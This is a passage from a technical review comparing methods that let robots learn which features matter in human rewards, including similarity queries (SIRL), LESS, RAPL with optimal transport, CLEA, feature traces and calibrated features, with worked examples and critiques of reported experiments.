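A similarity query has a clear set of options, the three possible pairs, but no suitable grounding. Suppose a pair stood for an equal chance of either of its trips. The formula would then predict that the owner tends to pick the pair with the highest average reward. In the earlier example, trips A and B keep the mug low and trip C carries it high. The formula correctly predicts that she picks A and B on a favourite-mug morning. But on a hot-meal morning it predicts a pair that includes C, while she still picks A and B because they are the most alike.

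A different grounding would not solve this, because similarity answers are equally probable under every reward built on a given representation. They therefore fall outside the framework, which Jeon and colleagues acknowledge won't cover every type of feedback. The answers would fit better if people took "alike" to mean "equally good", but people answer a different question in SIRL.

The framework is still useful if the robot is uncertain about the features as well as the weights. It can then combine similarity answers $S$ with preferences or demonstrations $D$:

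$$P(\phi, \mathbf{w} \mid S, D) \propto P(\phi, \mathbf{w}) \; P(S \mid \phi) \; P(D \mid \phi, \mathbf{w})$$

The similarity answers are evidence about the representation $\phi$, and the other data, $D$, are evidence about both $\phi$ and the weights. SIRL's two stages approximate this, except that $D$ never changes $\phi$.

The formula assumes that the weights don't affect the similarity answers. Bobu, Liu and colleagues suggest that this might not be entirely true, because some of their participants had trouble with trade-offs. For instance, an owner who is worried about her favourite mug may give height more weight when she judges which trips are alike. Her answers would then reveal something about the current size of her weights, but still not their sign.

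Jeon and colleagues also suggest that a robot could choose which type of feedback to request by calculating which would teach it the most about the reward. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. A robot that assumed its features were correct would never choose a similarity query by this rule, because it would expect to learn nothing about the reward from the answer. To choose one, it would have to consider that its features might be wrong.

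### Why IRL already needs a notion of similarity

Under the maximum entropy formula, adding near-copies of one trajectory lowers the predicted probability of the others. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both routes are equally good. The formula gives each a probability of 50 per cent. If two more routes are added on the right, almost identical to the existing one, all four get 25 per cent, so the predicted chance of going left halves. People's behaviour is unlikely to change that much.

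Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose that similar trajectories should share their probability. Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's usual score by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

The function $s$ measures how similar two trajectories are in their features. In the example, the left route has only itself as a neighbour, so its score is divided by 1. Each route on the right has three neighbours including itself, so its score is divided by 3. The right-hand routes together now count as much as the left one, so the probability of going left returns to 50 per cent.

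They tested this on people recruited online. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent chose left. A separate group of 37 people saw three good routes on the right, and 41 per cent of them chose left. That result differed significantly from the standard model's prediction of 23 per cent, but not from LESS's prediction of 47.5 per cent. With so few people, the study gives better evidence against the standard model than for the exact form of LESS.

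In IRL, the same formula determines how much the robot learns from a demonstration. If many similar trajectories have almost the same reward, the standard model gives the demonstrated one a low probability, and the robot learns too little from it. If few trajectories are similar to the demonstration, the robot can learn too much. In simulation, LESS and the standard model each inferred rewards more accurately than the other when the simulated people behaved according to that model.

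The results on a real robot arm were mixed. Twelve people gave demonstrations, and the researchers approximated the sum over all trajectories with random samples. When the task was to avoid a laptop, inferences from a single demonstration varied less between samples under LESS than under the standard model if the samples contained 100 trajectories or fewer. With 300 or more, there was no significant difference. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the standard model was more consistent. They could not check which model was more accurate because they didn't know the participants' true rewards.

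LESS needs a set of features to measure similarity, and a representation learned from similarity queries could in principle provide one. But the two methods may need different features. All the good routes in the online study were equally long, so if LESS measured similarity by length alone, it would treat them as identical and predict the same 23 per cent as the standard model. LESS needs a feature that records which side each route is on, even if the side doesn't affect the reward. A SIRL representation is supposed to leave out such features.

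### When the person has a different picture of the situation

IRL can also go wrong when the robot wrongly assumes that the person knows about an option. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A robot that assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

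Standard IRL infers a reward $R$ from a demonstration on the assumption that the person plans with the true dynamics $T$, the rules for how actions change the world. Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward together with $\tilde{T}$, the simplified dynamics that the person has in mind:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T})$$

They also give an upper limit on how much value a robot can lose by ignoring the difference:

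$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \; \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each step it is delayed. The last factor is the largest difference between the true and imagined effects of any action. The formula allows large losses but is not informative in Alice's case. If she thinks a passable door is a wall, the last factor is 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the limit is 180, but the total discounted rewards of any two policies differ by at most 20.

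The simulations are better evidence. Rane and colleagues used mazes in which some blocks had notches that a person could walk through. One simulated person preferred a pink goal but didn't understand notches, so she reached it in only one of three mazes and went to a yellow goal in the other two. Standard IRL confidently inferred that she preferred yellow. The model that also inferred how she understood the maze concluded, correctly, that she preferred pink.

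One hundred people watched the same paths, and 70 per cent recognised that this person preferred pink. In the three easier scenarios, at least 98 per cent were right. The researchers had explained the notches and asked directly whether the person in the maze understood them, which probably made the task easier. The joint model also had an advantage, because its designers had specified exactly which misunderstanding it should consider. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features and would need a less hard-coded approach.

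A preference query would avoid this mistake. If the robot shows Alice one trip through the unlocked building to the bakery and another to the restaurant, she can choose the bakery even if she hadn't known about the shortcut. Similarity queries also show her each trip in full, but her answers might not reveal what she believed before seeing them. These answers may help the robot learn which features she uses to judge outcomes, but they are less suited to learning which actions she thinks are possible.

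### What preference fitting recovers when the model is wrong

Both SIRL and ordinary preference-based learning use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one fixed reward. Real preferences may not fit this model. Suppose people prefer trip A to B 70 per cent of the time, B to C 70 per cent of the time, and C to A 70 per cent of the time, perhaps because they pay attention to a different feature in each comparison. No three rewards can reproduce these percentages, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

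*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that fitting finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true percentages. The closest model has the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the robot asks about all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward and so predicts 50 per cent for every pair. More answers will not remove the 20-point error.

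The result also depends on which questions the robot asks. If it never asks people to compare A with C, it can fit the other two pairs perfectly. It will then predict that people prefer A to C 84 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on simulated preferences, only some of which followed a Bradley–Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the model and 6.6 points when they did not. In both cases, the learned reward moved towards the same target as the data grew. A reward can therefore appear to have converged while its predictions about people remain inaccurate.

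A missing feature can cause the same kind of error. If the representation leaves out laptop distance, the robot uses the remaining features to fit the pairs it asked about as well as it can. When high trips in those pairs also tend to be far from the laptop, the robot will attribute to height some of the effect of distance. It may then fail on pairs where height and distance vary separately.

Even when the model is right, the choice of pairs affects how well the robot learns. Pukdee and colleagues find that a large margin and high connectivity help. The margin is the difference in reward between the options, and connectivity is high when the pairs cover the kinds of differences the robot will later have to judge.

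They tested this on four text preference datasets, using a design similar to SIRL's second stage, with a linear reward on top of a frozen language model representation. Training on HH-RLHF gave larger margins than training on SHP, but HH-RLHF's connectivity to the test data was less than a quarter of SHP's, and accuracy was 74 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for SHP. Four datasets are too few to settle this, but the result suggests that a robot should choose preference queries that vary every dimension of its representation.

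Another option is to change how people answer instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that teaches people to judge pairs of behaviours by the statistic a particular preference model assumes. That might make the data easier to fit, but the method then requires more effort from people because they also have to be trained.

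### When similarity queries pay for themselves

Suppose it takes $N$ similarity queries to train a representation. Each new reward then needs $m'$ preferences with the representation, or $m$ without it. For $K$ users or tasks, the total is $N + Km'$ answers with similarity queries and $Km$ without them. The two are equal when

$$K = \frac{N}{m - m'}$$

For example, if $N$ is 1,000, $m$ is 190 and $m'$ is 40, each new reward needs 150 fewer preferences. Since 1,000 divided by 150 is 6.7, using similarity queries reduces the total number of answers once there are at least seven users or tasks. For a single task, the robot would need 1,040 answers instead of 190.

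The break-even point depends heavily on how many preference queries the representation saves per reward. If it saves only 50, the break-even point rises to 20 users or tasks, and if it saves 10, it rises to 100. Similarity queries may also take longer than preference queries, because people have to watch three motions instead of two. If each takes one and a half times as long, the original example breaks even at 10 users or tasks instead of 7.

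Nobody has measured $m$ and $m'$ for real people in this way. Bobu, Liu and colleagues compared the methods' accuracy after a fixed number of preferences, but did not compare how many preferences each method needed to reach a given accuracy. SIRL outperformed preference-trained representations in simulation, so it plausibly needs fewer preferences, but the smaller effect in the user study suggests that the reduction could be modest.

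The calculation also assumes the representation is good enough. Bobu, Peng and colleagues review an experiment in which people taught a robot its features one at a time. Rewards built on those features had about a third of the error of rewards built on raw input, but the advantage disappeared when the features were noisy. If a representation lacks a feature that a new user cares about, there may be no $m'$ that reaches the required accuracy.

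Early users may also do the work of answering similarity queries, while later users benefit from the result. This is attractive for a company that sells thousands of similar robots, but less so for one household with an unusual kitchen, whose members may care about different features than other people do.

### When the rivals are the better choice

If a robot has only one task and one user, learning the reward directly usually takes less effort. The same is true when an engineer can already write down the important features, because similarity queries would then take up people's time to learn what the engineer already knows.

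Demonstrations are especially attractive when people can provide them easily or already have. In an extended abstract with the same title as the 2008 paper, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey point out that showing good behaviour is often easier than tuning an agent's parameters. For instance, a driver produces a demonstration on every trip to work but would have to stop to answer similarity queries.

Written text is another plentiful source. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learn an explicit reward for language models from expert demonstrations alone. Their method, PARED, describes each response by a small set of features and trains a simple classifier to distinguish the experts' responses from the model's own. They report improvements with and without earlier training on demonstrations. They also used PARED to train one model that adapts its responses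 to different audiences, so similarity queries are not the only way to serve people with different preferences.

The other main alternative is to learn from a large pool of preferences. If thousands of people compare behaviours in many different situations, their combined answers will probably cover most of the features that matter and break many of the spurious correlations. SIRL did better in simulation than networks trained on several people's preferences, but those networks had at most 1,000 preferences in total. The result doesn't show how SIRL would compare with a network trained on a million preferences that a company had already collected for other purposes.

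## Should "similar" mean alike, or equally good?

In SIRL, people judge which behaviours are alike, regardless of which ones they prefer. In RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), people say which behaviours they prefer, and the robot works out from their answers which ones count as similar. Ran Tian and colleagues introduced RAPL in *What Matters to You?* (2023) and tested it on a real robot arm in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024). It has learned single tasks from 20 to 150 rankings, but the resulting representation may not suit someone with different preferences.

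### What each side gains

Bobu and colleagues want a representation that many tasks can share, but the reward for one task may give little or no weight to features that matter in another. The preference-trained networks in their simulations did poorly, which supports this concern. However, those networks learned to predict rewards, and RAPL uses preferences differently.

Tian and colleagues want the robot to do one task the way one user likes it, so they ask for a "preference-based notion of similarity". This helps with features such as the slight tilt of the mug, which people may barely notice when they judge how alike two trips are. In a ranking, the trip that spills the coffee comes last, so the tilt counts as much as it does in the reward.

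RAPL also learns from camera images, whereas SIRL's input was a list of positions and angles. Images can differ in many ways that nobody cares about, such as the colour of the objects on the table. A ranking helps the robot ignore these differences, because videos that differ only in colour will be about equally good.

### From a ranking to a distance

The robot shows a person three videos, and she ranks them from best to worst. RAPL uses the best video as an anchor and treats the second as more similar to it than the third. It models the probability of this comparison with a softmax over the two distances from the best video, much as STE does, and training raises the probability of the recorded comparisons.

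Because RAPL embeds each frame of a video separately, it needs a distance between two sets of points. For this it uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Each video has a total weight of 1, spread equally over its frames. A transport plan $\mu$ lists how much weight moves from each frame of one video to each frame of the other, and moving weight costs more if the two frames are less alike. The distance between videos $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

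$$d(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = \min_\mu \sum_{t,t'} c(x_t, y_{t'})\, \mu_{t,t'}$$

Suppose each video has two frames, and the cost $c$ is simply the difference in the mug's height. (RAPL compares the frames' embeddings, for instance by the angle between them.) In video X the mug rises from 0 to 10 centimetres, and in video Y it falls from 11 to 1. The costs are:

| | Y, first frame (11 cm) | Y, second frame (1 cm) |
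|---|---|---|
| X, first frame (0 cm) | 11 | 1 |
| X, second frame (10 cm) | 1 | 9 |

Each frame has a weight of one half. Matching the frames in order gives a total of ½ × 11 + ½ × 9 = 10. Matching the first frame of X with the second of Y, and the second of X with the first of Y, gives a total of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. The second plan has the smallest total, so the distance is 1.

The example also shows a weakness of optimal transport. It ignores the order of the frames, so a video of the mug going up and one of it coming down are almost identical by this measure. A user who cares about the order of events could have trouble teaching it to RAPL, unless single frames show the order. This may not have mattered in the tests by Tian and colleagues, where the frames of an expert video and a preferred one matched up in order anyway.

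The lowest-cost plan is hard to compute exactly for long videos with large embeddings. RAPL therefore adds a bonus for plans that spread the weight more evenly, which allows a fast approximation called the Sinkhorn algorithm. The designer sets the size of this bonus, $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 3$ in the example above, about 5 per cent of the weight moves between frames in the same position, and the cost rises from 1 to 1.43.

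The distance formula in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* has a minus sign in front of the sum. This must be a misprint; the sign belongs in the reward. With the sign in the distance formula, very different videos would have a large negative distance, and the softmax would treat them as the most alike.

### From a distance to a reward

In most of the simulations, the representation is a vision network called ResNet-18, already trained to classify photographs. Tian and colleagues replaced its last layer with one that outputs 32 numbers per frame, and trained only that layer on the rankings. This is one reason RAPL needs few answers. But the new layer can only recombine what the network already extracts from an image.

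RAPL does not fit a separate reward function. It compares the robot's behaviour with a video of the task done well, and gives frame $t$ the reward

$$r_t = -\sum_{t'} c(x_t, y_{t'})\, \mu^*_{t,t'}$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ is the preferred video and $\mu^*$ is the transport plan between the two videos. If Y were the preferred video in the example, each frame of X would get a reward of −0.5, and the total would be −1. The highest possible reward is 0, for frames that match the preferred video exactly.

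RAPL therefore needs preferred demonstrations as well as rankings. In simulation, it had ten demonstrations for each task and compared each attempt with the closest one. The demonstrations could also come from the videos the person ranked highest, but only if the robot already does the task well sometimes. The reward also gives a lower score to anything that differs from the demonstrations, even if the user would like it more.

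### Results in simulation

A program that knew the true reward gave all the rankings in the simulations. The hardest tasks used a simulated Franka robot arm. In the grouping task, the imaginary user wanted the arm to push two objects to a goal together rather than one at a time. The clutter task added cubes on the table that the arm should leave alone, and the colours of the objects were irrelevant.

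With 150 rankings, an arm trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70 per cent of the time at grouping and 65 per cent at clutter, about as well as one trained on the true reward. None of the alternatives got much above 10 per cent, including ordinary preference learning, which used the same rankings to learn to predict a reward directly from each image. Doubling preference learning's rankings to 300 helped only slightly on the grouping task. RAPL's success rate on that task fell gradually with fewer rankings, to 65 per cent with 100, 58 per cent with 50 and 45 per cent with 25.

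Tian and colleagues also measured how well each learned reward followed the true reward over a video. The table gives the average rank correlation over 100 videos, where 1 means the two rewards put the frames in the same order. The last column gives the best result among four vision networks that used the same optimal transport reward without any rankings.

| Task | RAPL | Ordinary preference learning | Best network without rankings |
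|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, grouping | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Franka, clutter | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Kuka, grouping | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The last row tests transfer to a different robot. The rankings came from videos of the Franka arm, but the robot that learned from the reward was a Kuka. RAPL again did about as well as the true reward, while the alternatives hardly ever succeeded. Maps of what each network responded to suggest why. RAPL's network responded mainly to the objects and the goal, while the network from ordinary preference learning responded to the robot arm and the background, which are poor guides when the arm changes.

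The comparison with the other vision networks is convincing because they used the same demonstrations and the same kind of reward, and differed from RAPL only in the representation. The comparison with ordinary preference learning is less clear. RAPL used ten expert demonstrations that ordinary preference learning did not, so some of its lead may come from the demonstrations rather than from how it uses rankings. Ordinary preference learning was competitive with RAPL in a simpler environment of flat shapes, where the task was to push objects while avoiding a forbidden zone or keeping them together.

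The simulated robots also had an easier job than a real one, because they received the exact positions of the objects. Only the reward was computed from images, so that differences in success would reflect the rewards and not how well the robots could perceive objects.

### Twenty rankings from a real person

A person ranked the videos only in the hardware tests. A real Franka arm learned to pick up a cup by its handle, to place a fork in a bowl without touching the tines, and to pick up a bag of crisps by the edge without crushing them. The robot first learned each task from 100 demonstrations that mixed good and bad ways of doing it. The person then ranked 20 sets of videos of the robot.

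Twenty rankings are too few to retrain the robot directly, so Tian and colleagues trained RAPL's reward on them and used it to generate 200 artificial rankings. They then used these rankings to adjust the robot's behaviour by direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred actions more likely without trial and error in a simulator. They report that collecting 200 rankings from a person takes about a day for one task.

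The table gives the share of 15 test arrangements in which the user judged the robot's behaviour good. In the last column, a person directly supplied the rankings for the adjustment.

| Task | Before adjustment | RAPL, 20 rankings | Ordinary preference learning, 20 rankings | Ordinary preference learning, 60 rankings | 100 rankings by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
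| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bag | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

On average, RAPL did as well with 20 rankings as the robot did with 100 rankings by hand, and much better than ordinary preference learning did with the same 20. But a difference of 0.1 is only one or two arrangements out of 15, so the table can't show whether RAPL beat ordinary preference learning with 60 rankings on the cup or the fork. On the bag, a method that used no rankings scored 0.6. More trials and more users would be needed to know how many fewer rankings RAPL requires.

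### Equally bad for different reasons

All these tests used the same preferences to train the reward and to judge the result, so they don't show what happens when another user wants something else, which is the situation SIRL is meant for.

Suppose the owner wants her favourite mug kept low and away from the laptop, while her flatmate wants his hot meal carried high and away from the laptop. Being near the laptop has a reward of −1 for both people, while height has a reward of −1 for the owner and +1 for the flatmate.

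| Trip | Height | Laptop | Owner's reward | Flatmate's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | low | far | 0 | 0 |
| E | high | far | −1 | 1 |
| F | low | near | −1 | −1 |
| G | high | near | −2 | 0 |

The owner dislikes E and F equally, but for different reasons. If she ranks E, F and G, the two tied trips come first and G comes last. If she happens to put E first, RAPL infers that E is more like F than like G. But E and F differ in both features, while E and G differ only in their distance from the laptop. If she were asked, as in SIRL, which two of the three are most alike, she would pick a pair that includes G, so the two methods would draw opposite conclusions.

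Training on her rankings therefore pushes E and F together. Suppose, for simplicity, that each trip is a single point. A representation that stores only her reward then fits all her rankings perfectly, because whenever one trip is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is closer in reward to the second than to the third. This representation puts E and F in the same place. For the flatmate, E is the best of the four trips and F is the worst, but any reward built on this representation must give them the same value.

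The tasks in *What Matters to You?* contain the same kind of tie. In the task with the forbidden zone, having the object too close to the zone reduces the robot's reward by 2 points, as does leaving it two units further from the goal. A ranking based on this reward can't distinguish these two cases.

RAPL may not merge such behaviours completely. Its last layer has 32 outputs and starts from a network that already represents many differences, some of which may remain after a few dozen rankings. But the training does nothing to preserve these differences, and more rankings from the same user would tend to erase them.

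Pooling the rankings of several users doesn't solve the problem either. The flatmate ranks the same three trips E, G, F, which implies that E is more like G than like F. The owner's ranking implied the opposite, so no single distance can fit both rankings. SIRL can pool answers from people with opposite wishes if they care about the same features to a similar degree. Tian and colleagues leave feedback from several people to future work.

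For one user with one task, though, merging E and F does no harm and may help, because the representation then leaves out a distinction she doesn't need. If her wishes change, RAPL can go back to the original vision network and train a new last layer on new rankings. That would take perhaps 20 to 150 rankings and some new demonstrations. In SIRL's user study, learning each person's reward took 70 preferences, on top of the 1,000 similarity answers the group had already given. The tasks and inputs were too different for a fair comparison, but these figures don't suggest that a preference-free representation greatly reduces the data needed to learn each new reward.

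### Tests by others and later methods

A method similar to RAPL did badly in one test. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) compared several ways to learn a reward from videos of good and bad attempts by robots of different shapes, with a program supplying all the answers. On pairs of new videos, a reward based on ranked triplets picked the better video 67 per cent of the time, while ordinary preference learning was right 85 per cent of the time with far less data.

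Mattson and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the mixed quality of the videos or their use of straight-line distance instead of optimal transport. Another possible cause is an error in their formula. As printed, it compares the distance between the best and second videos with the distance between the second and third. A ranking isn't enough to tell which distance is larger, since the second video could be nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. Their text correctly uses the best video as the anchor, so the error may be only a misprint. But if the program followed the printed formula, many of its training answers were wrong.

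The same study gives some support to grouping behaviours by how good they are. Another of its methods sorted 600 videos into 18 groups of similar quality, then trained a network to match up the stages of the task within each group. Robots trained on the resulting reward did almost as well as robots trained with ordinary preference learning, which used 5,000 preferences. However, only the number of blocks that reached the goal mattered in this task, so two attempts could hardly be equally bad for different reasons.

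More recent work has mostly continued to build preferences into the representation. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) split the trajectories people have compared into preferred and non-preferred sets. They train a network to separate the two sets, and the reward for a new trajectory is its similarity to the preferred set as a whole. Because the method relies on what most of the preferred trajectories have in common, a few wrong labels should have little effect.

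They tested this on preference datasets for simulated robots, with up to 40 per cent of the labels reversed. Their method scored higher than a standard Bradley–Terry reward model in 16 of 24 combinations of task and error rate. On one dataset for a hopping robot, reversing 20 per cent of the labels lowered their method's score from 85 to 83 and the standard model's from 74 to 50. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the standard model scored 86 with 10 per cent reversed, which suggests that its results vary a lot by chance.

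This method treats non-preferred behaviour much as RAPL does. Training pulls together random groups of non-preferred trajectories, regardless of what was wrong with each one. Rajaram and colleagues say their experiments cover one criterion per task. For several criteria, they propose separate categories such as "preferred-fast" and "preferred-slow", but their example still has a single category for everything non-preferred. *CLARIFY* (2025), which addresses hard-to-answer preference queries, also builds preference information into its trajectory embeddings.

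*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) learns a representation first and preferences second, as SIRL does, but its first stage uses neither rewards nor similarity judgments from people. The paper also shows that, under certain assumptions about the representation, fitting preferences is mathematically the same as contrastive learning. The choice between RAPL and SIRL may therefore depend less on the training formula than on which distinctions the representation has to preserve before anyone states a preference.

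A direct test would be to ask the same people for both kinds of answer about the same videos, train one representation on each kind, and then use both representations to learn rewards that the rankings did not reflect. Neither SIRL's experiments nor RAPL's included this comparison, and the later papers don't appear to include it either.

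## Are there easier ways to find out which features matter?

Answering similarity queries is extra work for the owner, since it doesn't by itself get her mug carried the way she wants. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this work. Some methods learn from what people already do while setting up a robot, some have people teach one feature at a time, and some use a language model to guess which features matter. None of the experiments below included SIRL as a baseline, so they can only be compared with similarity queries indirectly.

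### Learning from what people try out

Contrastive learning from exploratory actions (CLEA), a method by Dennler and colleagues, learns from the options that people try out or ignore while customising a robot. People browse these options anyway, so nobody has to ask them to label anything.

Each of the 25 people in their first study designed four signals, for example to show that the robot was searching for an item or had found one. The participants chose from 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements.

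Suppose the screen shows options A, B, C and D, and a participant tries B and D. This gives four triplets. B and D count as alike compared with A and with C, and A and C count as alike compared with B and with D. If she tries six options out of 100, there are 27,636 possible triplets. But they all come from the same six choices, and in about 95 per cent of them, the two options that count as alike are ones she ignored, which is weak evidence of similarity.

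Participants could also design signals by answering queries that asked for their favourite of three options. Each query took 27 seconds on average, compared with 9 seconds for an exploratory action. Nobody timed similarity queries, but they also show three behaviours. If they also take 27 seconds each, the 100 queries that each person answered in SIRL's user study would take 45 minutes. CLEA's participants designed their signals in about 11 minutes of exploring.

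To test the features, Dennler and colleagues asked 42 other people to rank sets of five behaviours. They then measured how well a linear reward on each representation recovered a person's preference, which they defined as the position of that person's overall favourite. A score of 1 means the estimated preference points in exactly the right direction, and a random guess would score about 0. Features based on CLEA scored highest in 13 of the 15 comparisons, which covered three kinds of signal and five sizes of representation.

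That figure combines three versions of CLEA. Ten of the 13 wins went to a version that also trained as a variational autoencoder. This combination beat the autoencoder alone in 11 of the 15 comparisons, while CLEA alone beat the autoencoder in only six. People's choices therefore seem most useful as an addition to self-supervised training, which requires nothing from users. The winning scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.44, so even the best features recovered people's preferences only roughly.

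Dennler and colleagues also fitted neural network rewards and measured how often they predicted people's choices correctly. CLEA combined with an ordinary autoencoder did best for videos and sounds. For head movements, an untrained random network tied for first with two versions of CLEA. This result is a reason to be cautious about using CLEA for robot arms, because head movements are sequences of joint angles and so are the most similar of the three to the arm motions in SIRL.

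CLEA also depends on people's curiosity. Dennler and colleagues point out that people who already know a robot may have found the behaviours they like and stopped exploring. The method also needs options that people can skim. A still frame may be enough to judge whether a video looks interesting, but a trip with a mug is harder to summarise in one picture.

### Making the teaching less tedious

*Improving through Interaction*, by some of the same researchers, assumes the robot already has a representation and searches it for the behaviour a person likes best. The method is meant to make teaching a robot feel less like a chore, but it doesn't find new features.

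The person ranks a few behaviours in each round. If the robot chooses the most informative behaviours, they are easy to tell apart, but the robot expects them to be about equally good, so the person never sees any improvement. CMA-ES instead samples behaviours from a cloud of points in the representation and moves the cloud towards the ones the person ranks highly. The behaviours improve, but they look so similar that they are hard to rank. The new method, CMA-ES-IG, takes a larger sample from the cloud, sorts it into clusters and shows the behaviour at the centre of each cluster.

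In simulation, the most informative queries recovered preferences more accurately when the representation had four or eight numbers, while CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with 16 or 32, scoring 0.52 against 0.37 with 32. Fourteen people then taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot to make gestures, using representations of four and six numbers. On a scale from 0 for the worst method to 2 for the best, they gave CMA-ES-IG an average of 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and the most informative queries 0.63. The most informative queries were rated lowest despite having been the most accurate in simulation at about this size, probably because people could not see the robot getting better.

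CMA-ES-IG works only if behaviours that are far apart in the representation also look different to people. SIRL trains its representation to have this property, so similarity answers could be useful for CMA-ES-IG even if another method finds the features.

### Teaching one feature at a time

A person who knows which feature the robot is missing can teach it directly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) starts with a robot whose list of features is incomplete. When someone pushes the arm to correct it, the robot estimates how well its features explain the push. Suppose its only features are the mug's height and tilt, and the owner pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop. Neither feature changes, so no choice of weights explains the push. The robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks her to teach it.

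She does this with feature traces. She places the arm where the feature is strongest, here directly above the laptop, and guides it to where the feature is no longer present. The feature's value should fall throughout the trace. For each pair of states on a trace, the robot uses the Bradley–Terry model with the feature's value in place of the reward.

A trace with 21 states contains 210 ordered pairs, so ten traces give 2,100 comparisons. Training also encourages all the traces to start at the same value and end at the same value, which adds 90 more. One similarity answer contributes only two terms to SIRL's loss. But the comparisons within a trace overlap heavily, so they provide less information than the same number of separate answers.

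An expert provided 20 traces for most of the features Bobu and colleagues tested, and 40 for the two most complex ones. The network had trouble when its input included both positions and orientations, because it picked up spurious correlations between them. The researchers therefore gave it only the kind of input each feature needed, which a household user could not be expected to do.

The user has to isolate the feature with her hands, though she doesn't have to put it into words. This is easy for distance from a laptop and harder for something like slowing down near objects. A longer version of the work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), also has people teach every feature from scratch before they teach the reward. The resulting rewards were usually better than those from inverse reinforcement learning on raw states. The results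 were less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator, which the researchers had to use because of the pandemic.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A feature trace can be ambiguous too. When the owner guides the arm away from the laptop, she also moves it away from the cup beside the laptop and changes the arm's posture. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that she move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion while she rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. If she has moved only the laptop, its new position must be what made the motion acceptable.

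They tested this in a scene with a laptop and a cup side by side, where the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. Every network they tried learned to avoid both objects when trained on traces that moved the robot. When trained on traces that moved the laptop, one network learned a feature close to the correct one. That network represents each state by the position of the robot's hand relative to each object, so moving the laptop left has the same effect on its input as moving the hand right. Two more flexible networks learned to avoid too wide an area, and the original feature-trace network could not connect the feature to the laptop.

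The method can also teach preferences that no motion of the arm can express, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop. But Ngui and colleagues produced all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study. They also specified by hand each object's type and properties, such as whether a cup is open.

A designer could use this idea in similarity queries to separate "near the laptop" from "on the left". They could show the same motion in three differently arranged kitchens and ask which two trips are most alike.

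### When a feature matters only sometimes

The owner wants a full mug kept away from the laptop, but an espresso can go right beside it. SIRL needs new preferences when she switches from the mug to the espresso. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue in *Context Matters* that her preference for safety stays the same, and that the context changes how much distance from the laptop matters. They replace each feature with a calibrated feature, a network that adjusts the original feature's value using the full state.

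Suppose closeness to the laptop runs from 0 to 1 and the calibrated feature is closeness multiplied by how full the cup is. At a closeness of 0.8, a full cup gets a value of 0.8, a quarter-full cup gets 0.2 and an empty cup gets 0. One negative weight now covers all three cases. This works only if the robot's state includes how full the cup is.

To train the network, the robot names one feature and shows the person two states. The person says which state respects that feature better, or that they are equal. She might pick an empty mug near the laptop over a full mug in the same place. If the feature is distance from the stove and the stove is off in both states, she says they are equal.

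The simulations compared this method with networks that used the same number of initial queries to collect ordinary preferences. With only 5 to 10 further preferences for a new reward, calibrated features were up to 15 per cent more accurate. They needed a tenth as many preferences to reach the same accuracy. The gains were largest when context affected only one feature and all 100 initial queries were about that feature, which assumes the user could identify it. The gains were smaller when context affected all three features.

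Twelve people also taught a simulated robot how far to stay from a person depending on how sharp a utensil is, and how far to stay from a stove depending on how hot it is. Their ratings of the learned features improved with more answers but levelled off between 50 and 100 answers per feature. Each person answered 250 queries, including practice, in a session of 70 to 90 minutes. This is at least as much work as SIRL's participants did, and it requires a list of features that people understand.

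### Asking a language model

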